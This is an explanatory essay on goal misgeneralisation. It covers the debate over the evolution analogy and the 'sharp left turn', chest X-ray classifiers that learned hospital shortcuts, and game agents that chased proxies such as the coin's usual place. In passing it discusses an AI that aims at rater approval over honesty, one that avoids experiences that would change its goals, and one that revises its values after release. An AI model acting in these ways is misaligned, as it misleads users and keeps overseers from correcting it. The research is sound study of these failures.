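In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew more alarming conclusions from the comparison. Steven Byrnes quotes both in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review of the debate. Yudkowsky argued that a mind's abilities should carry over to new situations more reliably than its intended goals, because experience in any environment tends to correct false beliefs, which lead to failed predictions, while a wrong goal need not cause any. Soares expected that some future AI would suddenly become much more capable, which he called a "sharp left turn", and that its good behaviour would break down at the same time. He noted that humans did not start eating or having sex for the sake of their genes once they could reason about genetics.

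Byrnes adds that people caused their own distribution shift. They generate ideas, keep the ones that work and build on them without limit, which is how they invented ice cream and birth control. Mayflies, by contrast, encountered asphalt because somebody else built a road. A sufficiently inventive AI could, like people, create the situations in which its goals diverge from its designers' intentions. Good behaviour during testing would then be weak evidence about later behaviour, because the later options would not exist at the time of the test.

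Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) brought the comparison to a wide audience. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" uses evolution to warn that repeatedly selecting friendly AIs may not produce friendly AIs. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that enjoying sweet and fatty foods led our ancestors to eat healthily, but then technology produced fast food and Oreos. A small gap between what people pursued and what had helped them became a large one. This history of diet is too simple, for the reasons already given, but his point requires only that tastes persisted while the available foods changed.

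According to the economist Robin Hanson's review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the book also claims that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind does little to help predict what it will want in other environments, and that nobody could easily have predicted that humans would like sucralose or that peacocks would like enormous tails. As the review's title hints, an argument this general seems to apply to future humans' values too, since they will also live in conditions that nobody has tested. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that future humans, unlike AIs, will start from brains much like ours, but that answer depends on facts about AI systems that the comparison with evolution does not supply.

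### Does evolution resemble training at all?

The best-known criticism, Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), came before the book. It argues that the human leap in ability happened for reasons specific to evolution. Each generation of animals learns a great deal, but most of that learning is lost when the generation dies. Once humans could pass much more of it on, their abilities grew quickly. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* explains that Pope expects no such jump in AI because developers do not wipe a network's settings at the end of each generation, so there is no comparable loss of learning to prevent. A reply, *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, says that Pope's account is misleading about evolutionary history. This dispute is mainly about how fast abilities grow, and the argument about goals could still hold even if Pope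 is right.

Pope makes a different objection to the argument about goals, which is that evolution shaped the human genome but did not train any living person. The genome gives a person a capacity to learn and a set of inborn rewards, and the person then learns from those rewards. Someone who eats ice cream and enjoys it becomes more likely to eat it again, which is ordinary reinforcement and not a failure to generalise. The ancestor who hunted gazelles and the modern person who likes ice cream are also two separate learners trained in different environments, whereas goal misgeneralisation concerns one trained system that meets new conditions. He concludes that learning within a lifetime is the better model for AI training, and that developers have an advantage over evolution because they can choose the training data and the reward for each action.

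On Pope's account, any fault lies in the inborn reward, much as the boat-racing agent's fault lay in its score. Hubinger and colleagues call a mismatch between the designers' intention and the base objective an *outer alignment* problem, and one between the base objective and the mesa-objective an *inner alignment* problem. The human appetite for ice cream is an inner alignment problem if the base objective is gene copying and an outer one if it is taste. Both descriptions fit the same facts, so the example can't show which kind of failure AI developers should expect.

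Defenders of the analogy reply that a large language model also has two timescales. A long period of training fixes how it interprets text, and it then adapts to each conversation without any change to its weights. On this view, training corresponds to evolution and a conversation to a lifetime. The parallel is loose, because natural selection acts on whole organisms and changes brains only through DNA, while gradient descent adjusts each of a network's weights directly.

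Byrnes largely accepts Pope's objection and rebuilds the argument around it. He imagines a designer called Ev who makes humans on the African savannah 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and a set of inborn drives: pain to make them avoid injury, pleasure in sweetness to make them eat well, and curiosity to make them explore. She tests them on the savannah, adjusts a few details and leaves. When she comes back, she finds people exploring video game worlds from a chair, avoiding ladders out of superstition and taking drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them. In this version, Ev stands for the programmers and a human lifetime stands for AI training. Byrnes's theory of brain-like AI also begins with drives written by programmers, and he concludes that even a careful designer who writes every drive should expect surprises.

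This analogy is better than the original because it assigns the roles of designer and learner correctly. It also shows how much depends on Ev's absence, since a designer who stayed could have noticed the first ice cream parlour and changed the drive. Byrnes traces much of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much people will supervise future AIs and how much those AIs will act on their own. The comparison is most worrying for systems that invent things faster than people can check them, and least worrying for systems that people correct every day.

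### Turner's claim about reward

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, reached the conclusion in step 4 by a different argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In reinforcement learning, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Turner argued that this does not make the system want the reward itself. A dog that gets biscuits for fetching a ball might come to love fetching. He also pointed out that natural selection for fitness had not produced creatures that aim at fitness, so nobody should assume that training on reward must produce an AI that aims at reward.

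People often behave as he describes. Someone who has never taken cocaine can predict that it would feel extremely good and refuse it for that reason, because addiction would displace the things they care about now. Their reward system would reinforce taking the drug, but only if they tried it. A sufficiently capable AI might likewise avoid experiences that would change its goals, which would preserve bad goals as well as good ones.

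Critics replied that human brains do many things besides learn from reward, so people are weak evidence about AI systems. They also questioned whether a goal such as finishing the task could survive thorough training. If the reward always differs slightly from real success, a system that thinks about what will earn the reward can score slightly higher, and training will keep pushing it to do so. Suppose human raters prefer a confident answer to a correct one in 2% of cases. A system that aims at approval can then outscore an honest one on about 200 of 10,000 rated answers.

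That advantage isn't decisive, because other training pressures, such as a bias towards simple solutions, could favour the honest system. Byrnes prefers a weaker version of Turner's claim, that a system will not *necessarily* try to maximise reward. This version is easier to defend, but it leaves designers less certain what they will get, because a trained system might pursue the reward, the task, or something else that accompanied both during training.

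### Have humans failed by evolution's measure?

Jacob Cannell, who proposed imprinting as a model for giving AI its goals, rejects the second premise's suggestion of failure. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a debate with the pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre, he judges evolution's success by the number of copies of human genes. There are about eight billion people and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees or gorillas, so he estimates that humans have done more than ten thousand times as well as a typical great ape species by this measure. Human brains pursuing human wants produced that result, so any difference between those wants and fitness has so far done little to reduce it.

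TekhneMakre answers that the right comparison is with what people could achieve if they tried. Few men are eager to donate sperm, and many couples who could raise more children choose not to. Technology has made humans powerful, and one temporary effect is a larger population. TekhneMakre argues that one should judge what people want by what they do once the need to survive no longer limits their choices.

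Cannell replies that some people do work hard to spread their genes, including doctors who committed crimes by secretly using their own sperm in fertility treatment. More importantly, he does not think that individual failures matter. Selection works through competition among many variants, and in most species a large share of individuals have no offspring. A population can do well by evolution's measure even if most of its members pursue something else, because their deviations partly cancel out.

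Both sides have the facts roughly right. Cannell measures the total achieved and TekhneMakre measures the shortfall from what was possible, and a system can do very well on one and badly on the other. Which measure suits AI depends on how the future goes. If there are many AIs with different goals that limit one another, Cannell's comparison with a population is reasonable. He concedes that it fails if a single AI quickly gains control of the world, which he thinks unlikely. That would be like one medieval person taking over the world by magic, and he puts the chance that that world would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness at only 50 to 90%.

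Other critics object that natural selection has no goal. Sotala's title makes this point by describing fitness as a measure of how strongly selection acts on a trait, not something that anything aims at. During the debate, TekhneMakre comes to accept that evolution has no utility function, meaning no ranking of outcomes that it tries to achieve, because it cannot plan ahead. It makes little sense, then, to call humans "misaligned with evolution". But the argument about AI does not depend on that phrase. An error measure in machine learning has no aims either, and the argument requires only that a process selected strongly for one thing and produced an optimiser that pursues another.

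Sotala's more damaging objection is that evolution favours different traits as the environment changes, whereas someone training an image classifier can keep selecting for correct classification. So an AI should be more likely than a human to do what it was selected for. This weakens the analogy but is not a full reply, because Arjovsky and colleagues' network was also trained on one constant measure and still learned to judge digits by their colour. A constant measure helps only if the training examples include cases where the proxy fails.

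### One example and many possible outcomes

Evolution shows that selecting for a measure can produce a capable creature that doesn't pursue that measure, but it doesn't show how often this would happen in AI training.

A character in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, defends the comparison with evolution by saying that it is our only example of an outer process producing general intelligence. That is a good reason to study evolution, but one example is little evidence of how often such processes fail. Suppose someone begins by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After one failure in one trial, their estimate rises from 50% to 67%. Someone who began at 10%, with as much confidence as ten earlier trials would give, rises only to 18%. The two estimates differ because of the starting opinions, since the evidence is the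 same. Both calculations also assume that evolution and AI training are trials of the same kind, which is the point in dispute.

Other animals do not add to the human example, because they had no concept of genes and so could not have aimed at genetic fitness. Humans acquired the concept very recently, long after their other wants were in place. A language model is trained on text about human intentions and values from the start, so the concept its designers want it to adopt is available early. Optimists take this as a reason to expect better results from AI training than from evolution. Soares's observation that people kept their old wants after learning genetics does not refute them, since it concerns a concept that arrived late. But the optimists have not shown that an AI will adopt a concept merely because it has that concept.

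The critics' own analogies have the same weakness. Some compare training with selective breeding, in which a person watches the animals and chooses which ones reproduce. Breeders have produced tame and useful dogs, which is encouraging, but they too select on visible behaviour, and a dog that behaves well around its breeder may still chase sheep when alone. Experiments on trained systems, such as the game agents in a later section, are better evidence of how often goals go wrong, because researchers can vary one condition and count the failures.

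### Evolved values and the values to give an AI

All of this assumes that designers know which values they want an AI to have. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, ask whether evolution casts doubt on those values too. In an evolutionary debunking argument, our moral beliefs are unjustified because selection favored them for helping our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were true. Dale and Saad adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. You no longer have a reason to hold the belief, though it might still be true.

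A moral belief would then be related to moral truth roughly as sweetness is related to nourishment. One important difference is that a chemist can measure the nourishment in a berry without tasting it, while there is no agreed way to check moral beliefs against moral truth. Some debunking arguments challenge all moral beliefs. Others challenge particular ones, such as the belief that human interests matter more than those of other animals, which they trace to an evolved loyalty to one's own group.

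Dale and Saad call these arguments extremely controversial and do not claim that they succeed, but argue that they bear on alignment anyway. If the sweeping kind is sound, designers cannot even make a reasonable guess at which values to aim for. Telling an AI to follow "the true moral theory" would not solve the problem, because choosing that instruction is itself a moral judgement. The local kind is more plausible and could change which values designers aim for. For instance, it might show that leaving digital minds out of a vote on an AI's values rests on an evolved bias.

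The arguments could also disrupt a successfully aligned AI. A capable system will probably encounter them or work them out itself, and may then revise its values. If it first encounters them after release, nobody will have seen how it responds. Removing them from the training data is unlikely to help, because their premises are scattered through biology and philosophy, and a system that noticed the gap might infer that someone had a reason to hide them. Training the system to accept some of the arguments could lead to goal misgeneralisation. In Dale and Saad's example, an AI's teachers trace prejudice against other species to tribal instincts. The AI correctly learns to reject that prejudice, but then also rejects the special importance of friends and family.

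They think it is safer for an AI to change its values too little than too much, because people would have time to correct a mistaken refusal to change, while a mistaken change could make a safe and powerful system dangerous. They therefore propose a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks, in which any action requires the agreement of most or all members. In their small example, three copies of GPT-4, tuned to different moral theories, consider fabricated evidence that people believe early death is bad only because of evolution. The copies then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, and a single vote against is enough to prevent the killing.

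Dale and Saad describe this test as an illustration and report no results from it. The members, like a chick's several weak biases, guard against error only if they make different mistakes. Three copies of one model, trained on the same text, may well accept the same bad argument.

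## Chest X-ray classifiers that read the hospital instead of the disease

AI developers can choose their training data, which evolution could not do, but they often combine collections that other people made for other purposes. These can contain unintended proxies. A chest X-ray shows the lungs, but it also carries traces of the machine that took it, the patient's position and any marks the technician added. If one hospital's patients are much sicker than another's, traces that identify the hospital also help predict disease.

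An X-ray classifier gives each image a score for a disease. Researchers usually judge the scores by their AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The researchers trained neural networks on images from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, then tested them on images from other patients. They used the Indiana images only to test the pneumonia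 networks.

| Training images | AUC on new patients from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the small drops there in the first two rows could be due to chance, but the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 is too large for that.

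The AUC of 0.931 on the mixed test is suspicious, because the same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. It scored higher on the mixed test because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient has an AUC of 0.861 on that test.

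To check whether the network was using this difference, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but they varied how those cases were split between the hospitals. The third column below, calculated from the pneumonia rate at each hospital, gives the AUC of a rule that predicts pneumonia from the patient's hospital alone.

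| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | Hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it had trained on. When the rates differed, it did much better at the familiar hospitals but no better in Indiana. The Indiana scores have wide margins of error, so the gap between the last two columns is stronger evidence than the differences within the last column. Since the researchers changed only where the cases came from, the results are good evidence that the network had learned to use the hospital as a proxy for disease.

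A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Heatmaps of the regions that most influenced this network highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. The heatmaps came from the hospital network, although later papers sometimes cite them as proof that pneumonia networks rely on the token. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence.

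Training and using a classifier at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. A network could tell whether an X-ray came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its inpatient wards without error in 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

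Some of the difference between hospitals came from how the images were labelled, not from the patients. Mount Sinai images were labelled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sources. A network that learned to recognise Mount Sinai images was therefore also learning that hospital's labelling standard.

### COVID-19 and the marks on the film

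Early in the pandemic, developers of COVID-19 classifiers often took positive images from one source and negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a dataset the same way to see what networks learned from it. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in 2021, but the figures here are from the 2020 version.

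The researchers trained networks on two datasets. The first combined the 112,120 NIH images, none of which showed COVID-19, with a public collection of 408 X-rays, mostly from scientific articles. The second came from the region of Valencia in Spain and had 96,270 negative images from one hospital and 1,596 positive images from several. The researchers expected the Spanish dataset to contain fewer shortcuts because its sources were more alike. But networks trained on it had an AUC of 0.995 on new Spanish images and 0.70 on the first dataset. Networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from that dataset and 0.76 on the Spanish ones, losing about half of their margin over guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5.

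DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better on unfamiliar images. The two datasets also defined COVID-19 differently, because articles tend to print X-rays with visible signs of disease, while the Spanish labels relied on laboratory tests. When they counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had also seen possible signs of it, the AUC on unfamiliar images was still only 0.74.

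The researchers first made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a prediction, to find out what the networks were using. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left and right markers, arrows, and the edges of the image. The researchers then trained another kind of network to alter negative X-rays to look like positive ones, and vice versa. This network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease, but it also added or removed markers and changed the image borders.

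These methods suggest which features matter, but changing one feature by hand is a more direct test. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between an X-ray from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the negative patient (converted from the published log odds). The estimate for the positive patient remained near 99%, but the odds fell roughly 280-fold. Almost none of 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size had as large an effect. In another negative image, the researchers moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive images, and the estimate rose from about 1 in 76,000 to about 1 in 120. Each example involves only one or two images, so they show that these features can have a large effect, but not how large the effect usually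 is.

Even the AUC of 0.76 on unfamiliar images may overstate how well the networks recognised the disease. In both datasets, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images, so a network could use position as a shortcut in either. Testing at a new hospital can therefore miss a shortcut, much as replacing von Osten with another questioner failed to expose Hans. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19. They could not measure this share directly, so they infer it from the drop in AUC and from the shortcuts that work in both datasets.

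### Why training finds shortcuts

In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues collected many such failures in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. In their simplest example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, every star is at the top right or bottom left, and every moon is at the top left or bottom right. The network correctly classifies new pictures arranged in the same way, but calls a star a moon if it appears in one of the moons' corners.

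At Mount Sinai and NIH, the hospital predicted disease so well that a network that did not use it would have scored worse. A network may also learn a shortcut when the intended feature would work just as well, because of *simplicity bias*, an inductive bias towards features that are easy to learn. Harshay Shah and colleagues found in 2020 that a network may rely entirely on a simple feature even when a complex one predicts equally well or better.

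Part of the reason is that learning an easy feature removes most of the error that would have taught the network a harder one. Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues called this *gradient starvation* in 2021. It resembles overshadowing under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, although classifiers usually train on a different measure of error, called cross-entropy. For one image this is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Suppose the network adds up two features to get a score,

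*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, with *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

Gradient descent then changes each weight *w* in proportion to (1 − *p*)*x*.

In an invented case, both features always point to the right answer, but the easy one has a strength of 3 and the hard one a strength of 1. Both weights start at zero, so *p* is 0.5. The easy feature's weight grows three times as fast, so its contribution to the score, which is weight times strength, grows nine times as fast. When the score reaches 5, the easy feature supplies 4.5 of it and the hard one 0.5. The network now assigns the right answer a probability of 99.3%, and the factor 1 − *p* has dropped from 0.5 to 0.007, so learning has almost stopped. If the easy feature then disappears, that probability falls to 62%. If the network had trained on the hard feature alone, it would have kept learning until the probability reached 99.3%.

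In a deep network, the earlier layers that would have to compute the hard feature are trained on the same shrinking error. But when the easy feature is wrong for an image, the network gives the wrong label high confidence, so *p* is low and the error is large. The network can then reduce the error only by using the hard feature or memorising the image.

### Features that a network learns but barely uses

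A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the intended feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this with Waterbirds, a benchmark made by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. The task is to classify each bird as a landbird or a waterbird. In the standard version, the background matches the bird's type in all but 240 of 4,795 training images.

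They trained networks on three versions and measured each network's lowest accuracy across the combinations of bird and background. They then repeated the test with the birds on plain grey, taking the lowest accuracy across just the two kinds of bird.

| How often background matched bird in training | Lowest accuracy, land and water backgrounds | Lowest accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
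| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row was trained without any images of birds on the wrong background, and it did very badly on such images. But on images with no background, it recognised birds about as well as the others did. These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they may have learned a good deal about birds before the experiment began.

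Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks on images with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to classify, and the bottom half showed something harder, such as a coat or a dress. When the halves always agreed in training, the networks relied completely on the digit and got 0% right on the worst combination of mismatched halves. But when the bottom half was a second digit or a piece of clothing, a simple classifier applied to these networks' internal features could still identify it accurately. When the bottom half was a photograph of a car or a truck, this worked well only if the halves had disagreed in some of the training images (1% or 5%).

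These results qualify the earlier claim that networks ignore complex features. Harshay Shah and colleagues had looked only at the networks' outputs, and only in cases where the features agreed perfectly. Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen did find artificial examples, also in 2020, in which networks failed to represent a useful feature. Whether a network represents the intended feature, so that it can be recovered, seems to depend on how hard that feature is to learn and how often the shortcut fails.

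If the network has already learned the right feature, fixing the classifier can take little computation. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the features, much as in the sketch of gradient starvation. Kirichenko and colleagues retrain only that layer, using a small set of new images with equal numbers of each combination of label and background. On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on the hardest combination to about 93%, which matched or beat methods that need much more computation.

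However, a developer can assemble a balanced set only if they know what the shortcut is and have examples in which it fails. The NIH collection contained no COVID-19 cases, so nobody could have balanced hospital against disease in DeGrave and colleagues' first dataset. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried the method on more realistic medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can improve accuracy for the group on which the network performs worst, but that the retrained network remains susceptible to misleading features.

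### Incentives to choose and incentives to learn

Retraining the last layer treats learning a feature and deciding how to use it as separate tasks. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for cases where some mistakes are worse than others. Missing a case of pneumonia can kill a patient, while a false alarm is usually an inconvenience, so developers often make errors on pneumonia cases count more during training. The paper argues that this weighting gives a network the right incentive for choosing an answer but can weaken its incentive to learn about the disease.

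In the simplest version of their model, the network learns enough from an X-ray to justify a probability *q* that the patient has pneumonia. With an ordinary error measure, its best output is *q* itself. If errors on pneumonia cases count *w* times as much as other errors, the best output becomes

*p* = *wq* / (*wq* + 1 − *q*).

With *w* set to 99, a *q* of 10% becomes an output of 92%, 50% becomes 99%, and 90% becomes 99.9%. The developer wanted this caution, but the network now gives almost the same answer for very different patients, so it gains less from telling them apart.

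Suppose half of a group of patients have pneumonia, and the network could learn a sign that splits the patients into two equal groups, one with a 90% chance of the disease and one with a 10% chance. Learning the sign reduces the average error by 53% under the ordinary measure, but by only 31% under the weighted measure. In the extreme case where only errors on pneumonia cases count, the network can reach zero error by outputting 100% for everybody, without learning any sign.

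The alternative is to train without weights and apply the formula afterwards. Autor and colleagues compared the two methods on chest X-rays from the NIH collection and on CIFAR, a standard set of small photographs of animals, plants and objects. In each test they gave one class 99 times the weight of any other, and trained the network five times with each method. The table gives the average results. The error columns use the weighted measure, so weighted training should have had an advantage. The last two columns count correct answers with the same weights, so higher is better.

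| Class with extra weight | Error, weighted training | Error, weights applied afterwards | Score, weighted training | Score, weights applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (cloudy lung tissue) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
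| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Applying the weights after training reduced the average error in every case, by 7% for pneumonia and 27% for cats. In every case except infiltration, the worst run with this method did better than the best run with weighted training. The effect on decisions was smaller, and for two of the lung and heart conditions it was zero to three decimal places.

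The experiments show that weighted training did worse, but the reason is less clear. Autor and colleagues point out that weighting can strengthen the incentive to learn when probabilities are extreme. Only 0.3% of their training images showed pneumonia, so many patients would have had probabilities in the range where the argument is weakest. Giving a few images 99 times the influence may also make training noisier. The researchers reject a related statistical explanation because weighted training beat unweighted training when they left out the later adjustment. But that comparison doesn't rule out noise, since the unweighted network, without that adjustment, wasn't trained to produce the cautious answers that the weighted measure rewards.

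If a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor is justified in acting on any well-calibrated probability above 1%. The network should therefore estimate the probability as accurately as it can, and the doctor or the software can then weigh missed cases against false alarms.

Neither method would have prevented the failures at Mount Sinai. Both reward a network for using any information that predicts the label, and the hospital an X-ray came from predicted it very well. Autor and colleagues did not study distribution shift or test their X-ray networks at a second hospital.

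### What newer tests show

Researchers still disagree about which features image networks rely on. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Networks trained on ImageNet usually classified the pictures by texture, and many later papers treated this bias as a basic fact about image networks. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Tom Burgert and colleagues object that making a network choose between two conflicting cues is a poor measure of how much it needs either. They suppressed shape, texture or colour separately and found that standard networks depended mostly on local details of shape. The pattern differed between fields, with medical networks depending more on colour. Tests on ordinary photographs may therefore be a poor guide to what a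 medical classifier has learned.

Classifiers can also perform worse on new data from the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a COVID-19 network on X-rays that one institution had collected up to February 2021. Its AUC was 0.76 on other patients from that collection but 0.67 on a second collection from the same institution, which ran until January 2022. A shortcut could explain the drop, but so could changes in the virus, the patients or their treatment.

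The same year, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients drank beer, and reached an AUC of 0.73. A knee is unlikely to show this directly, so the networks were probably using traces of the clinic, the machine or the kind of patient. A network could use the same traces to score well on a medically plausible task, and no one could tell from the score alone.

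Some researchers now look for shortcuts in the data before training a diagnostic network. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes free software that checks large collections and flags images for a person to review. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each respond to one known difference, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these "detectives" can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the collection contains that shortcut. The method found differences in both sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of the three was BIMCV, the source of the positive Spanish images that DeGrave and colleagues had combined with another hospital's negative ones. A clean result rules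 out only the shortcuts that the detectives were trained to find, and a detective trained on sharpness would not detect a metal token or a raised shoulder.

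## Game-playing agents that learned the coin's usual place

An X-ray classifier gives one answer for each image, but an agent in a video game takes hundreds of actions in a row. If the agent has learned the wrong goal, it can pursue that goal skilfully for a long time.

Langosco and colleagues ran the first experiments designed to show goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns from rewards. They adapted games from Procgen, a collection in which a program generates the levels. Each agent saw only the pixels on the screen, and most trained on 100,000 levels.

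### A coin that moved

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the level. For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random place that the character could reach. The agents still dodged and jumped well, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the right-hand end.

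Training on varied levels had taught the agents to cope with new obstacles. An agent that trains on too few levels tends to memorise a series of moves, and it fails in a new level. But the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, so however many levels the agents played, they never had to choose between going to the coin and going to the end.

An agent that runs past a coin will sometimes touch it by accident, so scoring a few points in testing does not show that it was trying to get the coin. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would hit a coin it could not see. Their agents missed the visible coin a little less often than such an agent would, so the coin may have influenced them slightly. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training method, the agent scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or invisible.

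When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents ran past it far less often at test. Doing so in a larger share of levels helped more. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's place in every training level, but only within the last 20% of the level's length. Their agents then collected coins anywhere in the level, including parts where they had never seen one.

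### Cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues found the same failure in a maze game where a mouse has to find cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere within a block of squares at that corner during training, and made the block larger in steps. The agents got better at finding cheese in other places, but they kept using its usual location as a guide until the block was quite large.

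In another version of the maze, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so it could not rely on location. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of runs (n=102), excluding those in which it had to pass through the line to get there. Nothing in its training favoured shape over colour or colour over shape. Choosing the gem is a mistake only because the designers wanted it to seek lines, and the agent had no way to know that.

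An agent can learn to pursue a proxy that matches its target imperfectly, as happened in a game with keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening one used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having, but the test had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless and the delay reduced its return because later rewards counted for less. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying. Keys come up more often than opened chests, so they may have been easier to learn from, much as an animal learns faster from hunger than from the birth of offspring.

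### Two proxies in one agent

The agents in these games have two trained parts: a policy that chooses actions, and a value estimate that predicts how much reward will follow from the present situation. Training makes the policy more likely to repeat an action that turns out better than the value estimate predicted. Even though training links the two parts in this way, the policy in CoinRun learned to pursue a different goal from the one the value estimate rated highly.

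Langosco and colleagues compared the agent's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. A map of the pixels that most affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

The researchers then changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. The value estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so an agent guided by that estimate should have stopped there or turned back after passing through. Instead, in all 114 cases where the agent got that far, it went through the wall and kept moving right. The policy had learned to move right, and the value estimate had learned to associate the wall with reward, but the designers wanted the agent to get the coin.

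This makes it harder to infer an agent's aims from its internal numbers. Someone who looked only at the value estimate would have concluded that this agent was trying to reach the wall. Even if training had tied the value estimate to the coin, the policy might still have learned to run right.

### Shields, trees and needless questions

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin themselves, but an agent can also change its own surroundings, as two of Shah and colleagues' examples show. In one, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, and when a monster hits a shielded agent, both the shield and the monster disappear. The researchers trained one agent on games of 25 steps, when monsters are nearly always present and shields are worth collecting, then let it play for 200 steps. In the longer games, it often destroyed all the monsters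 but kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps, which included situations without monsters, did not make this mistake.

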